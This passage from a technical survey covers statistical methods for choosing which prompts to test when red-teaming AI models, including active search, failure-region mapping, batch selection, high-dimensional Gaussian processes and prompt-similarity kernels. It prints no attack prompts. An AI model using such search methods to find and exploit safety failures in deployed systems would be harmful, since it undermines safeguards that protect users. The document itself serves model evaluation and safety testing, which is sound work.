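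Gotovos and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, turned this idea into a procedure that stops once every prompt is classified. For each prompt it keeps an interval of plausible scores, which can only shrink as results arrive. Give or take a tolerance ε, it classifies a prompt as a failure when the whole interval lies above the threshold and as a pass when the whole interval lies below. It then removes the prompt from the list of candidates. The next test goes to the remaining prompt with the most ambiguous interval, the one that extends furthest past the threshold on its shorter side. With intervals of ±1.96σ, recalculated from scratch each time, this is the straddle rule. The tolerance allows the procedure to classify prompts like E once the interval around 0.501 is narrow enough.

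Gotovos and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, every classification is right to within ε if the Gaussian process describes f correctly. This guarantee requires very wide intervals. For a pool of 10,000 prompts and a 5% chance of error, their formula gives ±5.0σ at the first test and ±6.9σ at the 300th. A prompt with a prediction of 0.1 would then need a standard deviation below about 0.06 before the procedure could rule it out (ignoring the tolerance), which is hard to reach with 300 noisy tests. A tester with a small budget would have to use narrower intervals and give up the guarantee.

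Failures can also occur in several separate regions, and a search can miss some of them entirely. Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, studied a function with three inputs and six failure regions, together covering about a thousandth of the input space. After 200 evenly spread tests, the surrogate often missed some of the regions. With 30 evenly spread tests and 170 chosen by an entropy rule, it identified most of the failing points. So an entropy rule does not always get stuck, at least on smooth functions without noise. *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources* (2018) adds a third outcome, "within a tolerance of the threshold", to the entropy measure. It also sums the uncertainty about the boundary over the whole input space, whereas a plain entropy rule measures uncertainty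 at one point at a time.

Other rules target the inside of the region rather than its edge. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the test that should most enlarge the area already identified as above the threshold. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, used this rule to find safe settings rather than failures, in their case the sensor accuracies at which a simulated pendulum stays upright. The rule identified most of the safe settings with less than 1% of the simulations that a full grid would take. Huang and colleagues consider only prompts for which μ + βσ is at least λ, and next test the one with the largest variance. With β = 0, only C and E qualify, and C is tested next. With β = 1, D just qualifies, at 0.20 + 0.30, and is tested instead. Changing β alone can therefore change which prompt is tested next,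 as can changing the weight in the upper confidence bound.

### Collecting as many failures as possible

Many red teamers have the simpler aim of finding as many failures as they can before the money runs out. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this active search in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012). When only one test remains, the best choice is the prompt with the highest failure probability. One-step, or greedy, active search uses this rule for every test.

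The greedy form undervalues what one test reveals about others. Garnett and colleagues show this with three candidate tests, two of which always fail or pass together, while the third is unrelated. Suppose each linked test has a 30% chance of failing, the unrelated test has a 40% chance, and the budget covers two tests. The greedy tester runs the unrelated test and then one of the pair, and expects 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 failures. A tester who looks two steps ahead starts with one of the pair. If it fails, the tester runs the other, which is certain to fail too. If it passes, the tester runs the unrelated test. The expected total is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 failures.

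Garnett and colleagues proved that, on suitably built problems, looking further ahead can outperform looking less far ahead by any factor. But exact look-ahead quickly becomes impractical, because the work of looking ℓ steps ahead in a pool of n prompts grows like (2n)^ℓ. For a pool of 10,000 prompts, that is 400 million calculations for two steps and eight trillion for three.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, found a shortcut. They pretend that after the next test, the tester will spend the whole remaining budget at once on the prompts with the highest failure probabilities. If r tests would remain after this one, the rating is

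p(x) + the expected sum of the r highest failure probabilities after seeing the result for x

The second term favors tests that could reveal a large cluster. It shrinks as the budget runs down, so the search explores early and becomes greedy at the end without anyone having to set a weight.

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, most of the benefit came from the greedy rule. They searched about 119,000 alloys for the 4% that can form metallic glass. In 900 tests, random selection would find about 36, the greedy rule found 798 and the look-ahead rule found 815. In searches for active drug compounds with 500 tests each, the greedy rule found an average of 289 and look-ahead 303 with one description of the molecules, and 255 and 276 with another. Across these experiments, look-ahead found 2% to 8% more than the greedy rule. Each search started from one known hit, which helps the greedy rule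 a great deal, and a red teamer who hasn't found a failure yet would not have that help. Jiang and colleagues also warn that look-ahead may do harm if the model is wrong, because it passes up likely finds now for gains that the model only predicts.

### Why searches settle on one failure, and how to spread them out

In the table, C scores highest under expected improvement, the upper confidence bound with weight 2, and failure probability. All three favor high predictions, and C's prediction is high because C resembles A. If C also fails, the predictions for its neighbors rise, and the search will probably test one of them next. Repeating this can lead the search to test fifty rewordings of one prompt. Drug researchers have the same problem, since screening for the highest hit rate tends to produce compounds with nearly the same structure.

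One remedy is to pay less for each repeat. Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, sort the finds into classes and value a class with m finds at log(1 + m). The first find in a class is then worth 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. The one-step rating of a candidate is

sum over classes of p_c(x) × [log(m_c + 2) − log(m_c + 1)]

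where p_c(x) is the probability that x turns out to be a failure of class c and m_c is the number of class-c failures found so far. Suppose C would belong to the same class as A, while a failure at D would start a new one. C has the higher rating until that class contains seven failures. After that, D's 16% chance of something new is worth more than C's 84% chance of an eighth repeat. Nguyen and Garnett also built a look-ahead version, which found richer and better balanced collections than the methods they compared it with. The catch is that the tester needs classes, and a surrogate that predicts them.

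A diversity penalty uses similarity directly, so it doesn't need classes. For example, the rating could be p(x) minus γ times the similarity between x and the closest known failure. C has a similarity of 0.8 to A and D has none, so D overtakes C once γ exceeds 0.85. The penalty is easy to add to any rule, but γ is arbitrary, and a large value will steer the tester away from a region that contains several different problems.

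Determinantal point processes apply the same idea to whole sets. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets of items, in which the probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix. The matrix entry for prompts i and j is qᵢqⱼsᵢⱼ, where q is a prompt's quality, such as its failure probability, and s is the similarity of the two. For a set of two prompts, the determinant is

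q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

At equal quality, a pair with a similarity of 0.95 is about ten times less likely to be chosen than a pair with a similarity of 0.1. If the similarities come from a Gaussian process's kernel and the tester builds the set one prompt at a time, adding the prompt with the largest q²σ² increases the determinant most, where q is the prompt's quality and σ² is its variance after conditioning on the prompts already in the set. This rule favors high variance weighted by quality, so the quality term has to keep out odd, garbled prompts. Huang and colleagues use the log determinant of the embeddings' similarity matrix to measure the diversity of a batch of 100 inputs, not to select them.

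Huang and colleagues pick the topic of each input they generate by treating every topic as a slot machine with an unknown payout. A topic's rating is the share of its tests that failed plus a bonus that shrinks as its tests accumulate, so a topic with few tests eventually gets another try.

Penalties, determinants and topics all measure how different the prompts are, but the developer wants to know whether the failures come from different weaknesses. One weakness can produce failures under fifty topics, which would count as fifty different finds even though a single fix might remove them all.

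### Estimating an average

If the goal is the average score over the pool, the best test is the one that most reduces the variance of that average. This is the rule Huang and colleagues use for estimating performance. For a single test, the reduction equals

[average covariance between x and the prompts in the pool]² / (σ² + noise variance)

with all covariances taken from the current posterior. Compare two prompts in a pool of 10,000, each with a variance of 0.09 and a noise variance of 0.01. One is unrelated to everything else. The other has a correlation of 0.5 with 2,000 ordinary prompts. Maximum variance rates them equally, but testing the second reduces the variance of the average about a million times as much. The table leaves this rule out because μ and σ are not enough to calculate it. The tester also needs to know how C, D and E relate to the rest of the pool.

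When scores are graded, the average severity is not the failure rate, so the rule has to change. Garnett and colleagues propose active surveying, which picks the test that should leave the least uncertainty about the number of failures in the pool. This takes more computation than the formula above because it requires working through the possible results of each candidate test.

In their work on aircraft systems, Moss and colleagues choose three inputs in each round. One has high uncertainty, one is near the predicted failure boundary and one is drawn at random from the predicted failure region. They weight all three choices by how often the input would occur in operation. For the first two, this weighting fades over the rounds, so the search starts with common situations and later covers rare ones.

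### Choosing several tests at once

Agent runs can take hours, so testers usually want to run many in parallel. If they take the 20 highest-rated prompts, they may get 20 versions of the same test. Each prompt's rating should therefore take into account the prompts already running, even though their results are unknown.

If a rule depends only on variance, the tester can choose the whole batch in advance. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, extended the upper confidence bound to batches. The predictions stay fixed while the tester chooses the batch, but σ shrinks after each choice as if that test had already been run. Suppose w is 4 and the pool contains a twin of C, with the same prediction and uncertainty and a correlation of 0.9 with it. The tester chooses C first, with a rating of 1.45.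 The twin's standard deviation then drops from 0.19 to about 0.12 and its rating to 1.15, so the tester chooses D next, at 1.40. Gotovos and colleagues use the same idea to choose batches for level-set estimation.

Failure probabilities depend on the results, so active search needs another approach. Jiang and colleagues add prompts to the batch one by one and invent a result for each. They also tried rating the whole batch at once by averaging over 32 random sets of possible results. The table gives the average number of active compounds found in 500 tests across ten of the drug searches.

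| How the batch is filled | One at a time | Batches of 5 | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probabilities | 270 | 268 | 240 | 208 |
| Look-ahead, pretending each choice is a hit | 295 | 269 | 185 | 149 |
| Look-ahead, pretending each choice is a miss | 295 | 294 | 269 | 241 |
| Look-ahead, rating the batch as a whole | 295 | 301 | 281 | 264 |

When choosing a batch, assuming that each test already chosen will miss works much better than assuming it will hit. An assumed miss lowers the probabilities of similar compounds, so the next choice tends to be different, while an assumed hit fills the batch with similar compounds. With good batch selection, testing 50 at a time found only about 5% fewer hits than testing one at a time, and a team that wants its results in ten rounds instead of 500 would probably accept that. The loss from larger batches can be much greater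 in theory. Jiang and colleagues constructed problems where it grows almost in proportion to the batch size, because each result helps determine where to test next.

In *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection*, Wang, Lin and Li (2015) choose all the tests in a batch together, by how much information they should provide about the failure boundary. This avoids inventing results for tests that haven't been run, but there is no exact formula for the expected information, so rating each batch takes a simulation.

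### When some tests cost more than others

So far every test has had the same price. When prices differ, the usual adjustment is to divide each test's rating by its price. Suppose C is a long agent task that costs $10, D costs $2 and E costs $4. The expected number of failures per dollar is 0.084 for C, 0.08 for D and 0.125 for E, so the next test is E instead of C.

Dividing by cost can go wrong when the budget is nearly used up. If the tester has $10 left, choosing E first leaves too little for C. Adding D then brings the expected total to 0.66 failures, with $4 unspent, whereas C alone would have given 0.84. Dividing by cost also favors short tasks. A tester who is worried about what an agent does in its third hour should set aside part of the budget for long runs, or the method may never choose them. The cost of an agent run is often unknown until it ends, so the tester may need a second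 surrogate to predict it.

Sometimes the tester can pay for a more precise measurement, choosing among several noise levels with different prices. Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016) cover this case in *Truncated Variance Reduction*. Their algorithm reduces variance only among prompts that could still be the maximum or, in level-set estimation, among prompts it has not yet classified.

In red teaming, the choice might be between two judges. Suppose a careful judge costs $2 and gives a noise variance of 0.01, while a cheap one costs 10 cents and gives 0.09. For C, a test with the careful judge removes about 2.7 times as much variance. If the run costs $10, the totals are $12 and $10.10, and the careful judge removes more than twice as much variance per dollar. If the run costs one cent, the cheap judge removes nearly seven times as much variance per dollar.

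## Does the method survive inputs with hundreds of dimensions?

Every rule in the last section needs a surrogate whose predictions distinguish one untested input from another. A few hundred tests can be enough to fit such a surrogate when inputs have two dimensions, but may provide almost no information about f when they have a hundred, unless f is much simpler than it could be.

### A runway detector with two inputs

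Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the glide-slope angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator drew the image for each pair of values, and a test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. They specified how often each pair should occur in operation, with most angles close to 3 degrees and short distances more common than long ones.

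In each round, Bayesian Safety Validation picks one test with each of the three rules described in the last section: an exploration rule, a boundary rule and a failure rule that samples the predicted failure region. After 333 rounds, 571 of the 999 tests had failed. The surrogate's estimate of the failure rate in operation was 0.58%, so 999 random tests would have found about six failures. The method's lift was therefore nearly 100. It also worked when the outcomes were partly random. In a simulation with one input, about 9% of the selected runs failed, compared with 0.041% of ordinary runs.

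Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so nobody can check the 0.58%. Moss and colleagues measured accuracy on three artificial problems with two inputs each and known failure rates. They compared their rules with four methods that spread tests out without using earlier results, and fitted the same Gaussian process each time. The table gives the error in the estimated failure rate after 999 tests, as a percentage of the true rate.

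| How the tests were chosen | One failure region | Two square regions | Three smooth regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube (random but evenly spread) | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence (evenly spread) | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| The three rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The rules had a large advantage on the first two problems, but a regular grid did almost as well on the third. On the first problem, drawing tests from the operating distribution gave no estimate within 252,500 tests, presumably because it never produced a failure.

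Moss and colleagues also tried the rules separately on the problem with two square regions, with 90 tests each time. The failure rule found the most failures, in 71% of tests, but its estimate of the failure rate was off by 22%. The boundary rule's estimate was off by 94%, since without exploration it can concentrate on one region and miss the other. Exploration alone found few failures, but its estimate was off by only 4.4%, close to the 3.6% for all three rules together. So most of the accuracy came from exploration, which gets harder as inputs are added.

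Having only two inputs also let Moss and colleagues estimate the failure rate by averaging the surrogate's predictions over a grid of 500 by 500 points. With ten inputs, a grid this fine would have about 10²⁷ points. They knew the operating distribution too, so they could start exploring where failures would matter most. The failures formed connected regions, so finding one helped locate others. They suggest adding inputs such as roll angle, weather and time of day, but did not test this.

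### Why distant tests stop being informative

The difficulty with many inputs follows from a short calculation. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and two points are drawn at random. Their squared distance is on average 1/6 per input, or d/6 for d inputs. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 0.5, the correlation at that distance is

exp(−(d/6) / (2 × 0.5²)) = exp(−d/3)

| Inputs | Mean squared distance | Correlation, length scale 0.5 | Correlation, length scale 0.5√d |
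|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.72 |
| 768 | 128 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹² | 0.72 |

Testing more points does not help much, because in high dimensions nearly all random points are about equally far apart. With 100 inputs, even the nearest of 300 random tests would typically have a correlation of only about 10⁻¹⁰ with a new point. The surrogate would then predict the prior mean for every untested point, with the full prior uncertainty, as if nobody had run any tests. (Text embeddings don't fill a cube evenly, so a tester has to measure the distances in an actual prompt pool.)

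Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, checked how many evenly spread tests it takes to overcome this problem with the same kernel and length scale. With 18 inputs, the model needed about 3,000 tests before it was visibly different from one that treats all points as unrelated. With 24 inputs, 5,000 tests were not enough.

They also proved that expected improvement becomes a local search in this situation. Suppose the tests so far are unrelated to each other under the model, and each candidate correlates with at most one of them. If the best score is above the prior mean, the candidate with the highest expected improvement must have a correlation ρ with the best test that satisfies

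ρ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ (b − m)/s

where b is the best score so far, m is the prior mean and s is the prior standard deviation. In the worked example with prompts A to D, b is 0.9, m is 0.2 and s is 0.30, so ρ must be at least 0.79. With a length scale of 0.5, that means a distance of no more than 0.34. Two random points in a 100-dimensional cube are about 4 apart. The search therefore stays very close to its best result and ignores the rest of the space, even though the model's uncertainty there is at its maximum.

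### What the regret bound guarantees

The upper confidence bound has a formal guarantee, which depends heavily on the number of inputs. The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the highest possible score and the score of the input that the tester actually ran. For a finite pool, Srinivas and colleagues proved that with high probability the total regret after T tests is at most

√(C T β_T γ_T)

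if f really is a draw from the Gaussian process. C depends on the noise, and β_T is the square of the rule's weight on uncertainty, which grows slowly with the pool size and the number of tests. The important term is γ_T, the maximum information gain, which is the most that any T tests could reveal about f:

γ_T = the largest possible value of ½ ln |I + K/σ²|

For example, with a prior variance of 0.09 and a noise variance of 0.01, two unrelated tests have an information gain of 2.30, while running the same prompt twice gives only 1.47. The bound on average regret falls toward zero if tests overlap, because γ_T soon levels off, but it never falls if every test is unrelated to the others, because γ_T then grows in proportion to T.

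For the squared-exponential kernel with a fixed length scale, γ_T grows like (ln T)^(d+1). Ignoring constants and the slow growth of β_T, the bound on average regret is the square root of (ln T)^(d+1)/T. After 300 tests, the bound is about 0.79 with two inputs and 1.9 with three. If scores run from 0 to 1, average regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is already useless with three inputs. With 100 inputs, it would take about 10²⁸⁴ tests for the bound to fall below 1.

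Better proofs have helped only a little. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, derived a much tighter bound for Matérn kernels. With 100 inputs and ν = 5/2, halving the bound on average regret now takes 2⁴² (about four trillion) times as many tests, down from 2⁴⁰⁴² under the original result. For both kernel families, the upper bounds now nearly match known lower bounds that hold for any algorithm on the hardest functions of a given smoothness, so a cleverer selection rule could not do much better on those functions.

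But these results describe the worst case, and a real f may be much easier. The bound depends heavily on what we assume about f. With a linear kernel, total regret grows like d√T, so with 100 input dimensions the bound on average regret falls below 1 after about 10,000 tests, again ignoring constants.

### Assuming a simpler function

For a long time, researchers thought that Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process was limited to about 20 inputs unless the problem had some special structure. They developed several ways to exploit such structure. Trust-region methods, such as TuRBO, restrict the search to a box around the best result, where tests are close enough together that one result helps predict another. Random-subspace methods, such as REMBO, search a low-dimensional slice of the space, which works only if the slice contains good points. SAASBO uses a sparse prior, which assumes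 that only a few inputs matter. It averages over many possible kernel settings, which is so slow that studies usually stop it after 500 tests or fewer.

Hvarfner and colleagues argued that all of these methods work by simplifying the model, and that a tester can do this directly. They multiplied the prior's typical length scale by √d, which keeps the correlation between random points the same however many inputs there are, as the last column of the distance table shows. They kept most of the standard method, including a squared-exponential kernel and a numerically stable form of expected improvement, and called the result "vanilla" Bayesian optimization (Vanilla BO).

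Five of the six tasks below come from their experiments, and later studies added the rover. The last column assumes a budget of 1,000 tests, as in the later comparisons.

| Task | Inputs | What the inputs control | Tests per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 60 | the path of a vehicle around obstacles | 17 |
| MOPTA08 | 124 | materials, gauges and shapes in a car design | 8 |
| Lasso-DNA | 180 | penalties in a regression on DNA data | 6 |
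| SVM | 388 | settings of a machine learning model | 2.6 |
| Ant | 888 | the movements of a simulated four-legged robot | 1.1 |
| Humanoid | 6,392 | the movements of a simulated two-legged robot | 0.16 |

Vanilla BO had the best results on Lasso-DNA, SVM and Humanoid. SAASBO beat it on MOPTA08, and a subspace method, helped by starting points near the center of the space, beat it on Ant. The Humanoid result is especially surprising because 1,000 tests are too few even to measure the slope of f in each of 6,392 directions.

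On artificial functions in which only four or six inputs mattered, SAASBO did best on average, as expected from its assumption that few inputs matter. Vanilla BO came second, although its prior assumes that every input matters a little. It also doesn't need to identify the important inputs to do well. Three of the 388 inputs in the SVM task are known to matter most, but after 250 rounds vanilla BO's fitted length scales did not consistently single them out.

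### Why longer length scales help

*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) traced part of the earlier failures to a numerical problem. Software usually fits length scales by starting from a default value, about 0.69 in one popular library, and following the gradient of the likelihood. With many inputs, every correlation at that length scale is practically zero, and a small change in the length scale leaves it there. The gradient is therefore also practically zero, so the optimizer stays at the starting value regardless of the scores.

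To fix this, they started at √d/10 instead, which is 1 for 100 inputs and about 8 for Humanoid. They compared the two starting values on four of the tasks above. The default gave satisfactory results on MOPTA08 and Lasso-DNA but failed on Ant and Humanoid, where the search behaved like random testing. With the scaled start and some local sampling, plain maximum likelihood did better than Vanilla BO's prior on MOPTA08 and Ant and slightly worse on Lasso-DNA and Humanoid.

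Acquisition functions have a similar problem. They are almost flat far from any test, so an optimizer has little slope to follow. Many methods also try candidates close to the best results, changing about 20 inputs at a time. A tester who computes the acquisition function for every prompt in a fixed pool can pick the highest value without a gradient, but still has to fit the length scale.

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that success on problems with around 1,000 inputs comes from local search, not from a well-fitted surrogate. Part of their evidence is that Vanilla BO explored the least of the methods they compared, as measured by the shortest path through all the points each method tested. They also warn that the benchmarks MOPTA08 and Lasso-DNA have a simple structure that favors long length scales, so researchers may be tuning their methods to these benchmarks.

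### Even simpler surrogates

If long length scales help by making the model smoother, a linear model should be worth trying. But in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary linear kernel fails on many of the tasks. Its predictions and uncertainty can always increase toward the edge of the space, so the search tests only points on the boundary, often in the corners.

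They fixed this by projecting the inputs onto a sphere before applying the kernel, so that every point is equally far from the center. With 1,000 tests per task, this linear model matched the best existing methods on all six tasks. Adding curvature with polynomials up to the fifth degree made almost no difference. On molecular design tasks with 256 inputs and 20,000 tests, the linear model clearly beat a method that approximates a full Gaussian process. The linear model could use all the data without approximation because its computation grows only in proportion to the number of tests.

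*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) simplifies the kernel differently, by replacing vanilla BO's separate length scale for each input with a single shared one. The likelihood depends on the length scales only through the distances between pairs of tests. Ten tests form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 inputs, some combinations of separate length scales fit the data exactly equally well but can give different predictions for untested points. For an embedding of 768 numbers, this ambiguity is certain with fewer than 40 tests, and a weaker form can last much longer.

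Tang and colleagues compared a version with one shared length scale to a version with a separate length scale for each input, over 1,000 tests, with ten runs of each. They first used artificial functions with 100 inputs. Each input had its own true length scale, which should favor the separate version. The shared version still found better values when the true length scales differed moderately, but the separate version did better at the most extreme setting, where they could differ by a factor of up to 199. On six practical tasks with 100 to 6,392 inputs, the shared version was clearly better on two robot-control problems, with 102 and 1,003 inputs. Its advantage on a rover problem was less certain, the SVM results leaned toward the separate version, and the Humanoid results were mixed.

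### How reliable are the comparisons?

In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) reran six leading methods and random search on the tasks in the table above. Most methods had 1,000 tests per task and 20 repetitions. The ranking was almost the same on every task. Adding trust regions to Vanilla BO or removing its local sampling did not change its performance on the problems shown in the paper. TuRBO did need local sampling, probably because its version of Thompson sampling cannot use gradients to refine a candidate.

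This seems to conflict with Papenmeier and colleagues' emphasis on local search, but a search can stay local without a trust region or specially generated candidates, because expected improvement itself can favor points near the best result. Another experiment in *BO-Arena* fits this explanation. On problems with about 20,000 tests, the surrogate used only the latest 100 results, and the search was still competitive with a much more complex method that uses all of them.

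Doumont, Christie and colleagues also found that several recent papers had left out Vanilla BO or used a weaker version of it, which made new methods look better than they were. They see no compelling evidence so far that neural networks or other complex surrogates outperform a well-implemented Gaussian process on these problems. However, their own ranking may not hold on other problems. On three artificial functions with 100 inputs, a different method won each time by a wide margin.

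### Is the uncertainty right?

These studies mainly judge a method by the best value it finds, which is also what a red teamer looking for the worst failure wants. Mapping all the failures or estimating a failure rate is harder, because the predictions and their uncertainty have to be accurate across the whole pool, including the parts that a local search never visits. A method that is good at finding the worst failure can therefore still do badly at these tasks.

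Doumont, Fan and colleagues found that a model's predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it optimizes. They fitted three models to 400 evenly spread points and predicted 100 others. The squared-exponential model was generally the most accurate, while the ordinary and spherical linear models were about equally inaccurate. Yet the spherical model was an excellent optimizer and the ordinary one was poor. When they instead fitted the models to 400 points from an actual search and predicted the next 100, all three were about equally accurate, perhaps because f is close to linear within the small region that the search had reached. A model's accuracy on the tests chosen by a search is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest of the pool.

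The stated uncertainty is even less reliable, because it depends strongly on the assumed length scale. Suppose we run 300 random tests of a function with 100 inputs, using the same prior and noise variances as in the worked example. With a length scale of 0.5, the standard deviation at an untested point stays at 0.30, as if we had run no tests. With a length scale of 5, it falls to roughly 0.1 almost everywhere. When the settings are fixed, the scores don't affect either figure. If f is actually jagged, the model with the longer length scale will be confident and wrong across most of the pool, including any small clusters of failures it has missed.

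Fitting the length scale to the scores should prevent this, but it takes a lot of data. Papenmeier and colleagues drew functions with 50 inputs and a true length scale of 1, then fitted them with a common prior whose peak was at 1/3. After 1,000 random tests, the fitted length scales were still close to 1/3. Maximum likelihood has no prior to bias its estimates, but they varied widely between functions when there were few tests.

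Tang and colleagues come closest to testing the uncertainty itself. They fitted models to evenly spread points and scored the predictions at other points with a measure that penalizes both errors and misplaced confidence. A shared length scale did better than separate ones at every number of inputs and tests they report, even though the true length scales differed. This is encouraging for simple models, but it only ranks them, and the better one could still be overconfident. It also doesn't show coverage, which is how often the true score falls inside the predicted interval. A tester can estimate coverage by setting aside some randomly chosen tests, predicting a 95% interval for each score (with the noise included), and counting how many scores fall inside. If the intervals are accurate, about 47 or 48 out of 50 scores should.

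## Do similar prompts fail in similar ways?

Even with a well-chosen length scale, a Gaussian process helps only if the prompts its kernel treats as similar to a failure are more likely to fail than the rest of the pool. This depends partly on how the tester describes the inputs, and there are at least five ways to describe them.

| Description of an input | Two inputs are similar when | Needed in advance |
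|---|---|---|
| General text embedding | their meanings are close | nothing |
| String kernel | they share words or characters in the same order | nothing |
| Encoder tuned on past evaluations | past scores suggest that such inputs fail together | scores from earlier evaluations |
| Scores of other models | the same earlier models failed on both | several models' scores on every item in the pool |
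| Named scenario settings | their topic, role, number of turns and so on match | a list of settings |

### What each description captures

A general embedding works on any text, but meaning is only loosely related to whether a model refuses. A homeowner's question about how burglars open locks can be very close in the embedding to a burglar's request for the same information.

A string kernel compares the wording instead. It counts the sequences of words or characters that two texts share, usually giving less weight to sequences with gaps. "How do I reset a router?" and "How do I reset a password?" share five of their six words, while "My internet box needs restarting" shares none with the router question, although both are requests for nearly the same help. This kernel would suit failures that depend on a phrase or template better than failures that depend on a topic. Lin, Letham and colleagues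 (2026) note in *Embedding by Elicitation* that it doesn't help generate candidates, so the tester still has to list or sample texts to compare.

Tuning an encoder on past evaluations can make prompts that get similar results sit closer together in the embedding. Huang and colleagues add a small trainable network to a fixed embedding, then adjust it to make the scores from earlier evaluations as probable as possible. A 2026 experiment gives an idea of how much information about failures such tuning can extract from a prompt. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues ran 6,000 prompts once on each of seven open-weight models, and a judge labeled 3.7% of the responses harmful. They then trained five classifiers on these results and tested them on new prompts without showing them the responses. For four of the classifiers,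 46% to 49% of the cases they flagged were real failures, about 13 times the base rate. The fifth did little better than chance.

That lift is probably higher than a red teamer would get. The classifiers learned from the same seven models they were tested on, so the result doesn't show that tuning carries over to a new target model. The prompts also came from four very different datasets, including ordinary chat, so some of the lift may come from telling the datasets apart.

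Huang and colleagues also build a kernel that ignores the text. Suppose N earlier models have answered every item in the pool, and yᵢ(x) is the score of model i on item x. The prior mean for x is the average of these scores, ȳ(x), and the kernel is their sample covariance:

k(x, x′) = [1/(N − 1)] Σᵢ (yᵢ(x) − ȳ(x)) (yᵢ(x′) − ȳ(x′))

For example, suppose five models have answered three prompts. Models 1 and 2 failed on prompt P, models 1, 2 and 3 failed on Q, and models 4 and 5 failed on R. With failures coded as 1, each prompt has a variance of 0.30. The covariance is 0.20 between P and Q and −0.20 between P and R. Now suppose a new target model fails on P and the noise variance is 0.01. The prediction for Q rises from 0.60 to 0.99 and the prediction for R falls from 0.40 to 0.01, which are large changes to base on five models.

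This kernel doesn't work for a newly written prompt, because no earlier model has answered it. It also gives zero variance to any prompt on which all the earlier models had the same score, so no test can change the prediction for that prompt. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, 159 of the 1,535 harmful responses came from a model that was the only one of the seven to fail on that prompt. A kernel built from the other six models would have treated each of these prompts as certainly safe. These are the kind of failures a red teamer wants to find, though some may be luck, since each model answered each prompt only once.

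The kernel should work better when the earlier models are closely related to the target. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same errors when they share a developer or a base architecture. Mishra and colleagues found 43 prompts on which all three Gemma models failed and none of the other models did. Huang and colleagues therefore use only models that behave like the target, and make no estimate if they have fewer than three such models.

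On all nine benchmarks, the score kernel gave the most accurate estimate of Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error. The tuned encoder was more accurate than the raw embedding on seven of them.

The simplest way to describe a prompt is by named settings, such as the topic, the role the user claims and the number of turns. This leaves only a handful of inputs, but all prompts with the same settings become one point, so the surrogate has to treat any differences between them as noise.

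### A direct test on 5,694 prompts

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested whether failures on some prompts help predict failures on others. It used 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark whose risk categories come from regulations and policies. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, each gave five responses to every prompt and then another 150 in a separate run. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

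Five responses per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate. Qwen's rate was 7.50% with five responses and 7.54% with 150, and Gemma's was 0.63% with both. But five responses missed many of the prompts that can fail. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had no failures in five responses, 790 (16.0%) produced at least one in the run of 150. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) did. Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures.

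They then ranked the prompts that had no early failures, using only the early results from other prompts. Their main ranking came from XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost used a 1,024-number embedding and 35 simple text features, such as length and readability. When ranking a prompt, they left every prompt with the same intent out of the training data, so the method could not succeed just by recognizing near-copies. The table shows the hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth of prompts.

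| Ranking | Qwen, 493 prompts | Lift | Gemma, 561 prompts | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 79 | 1.00 | 21 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text features | 201 | 2.54 | 40 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, embedding only | 193 | 2.44 | 37 | 1.73 |
| XGBoost, text features only | 196 | 2.48 | 24 | 1.12 |
| XGBoost, benchmark labels only | 99 | 1.25 | 32 | 1.50 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text features | 129 | 1.63 | 33 | 1.54 |
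| Average similarity to the five nearest early failures | 190 | 2.40 | 36 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 nearest prompts with early failures | 183 | 2.31 | 39 | 1.82 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 0.82 | 35 | 1.64 |

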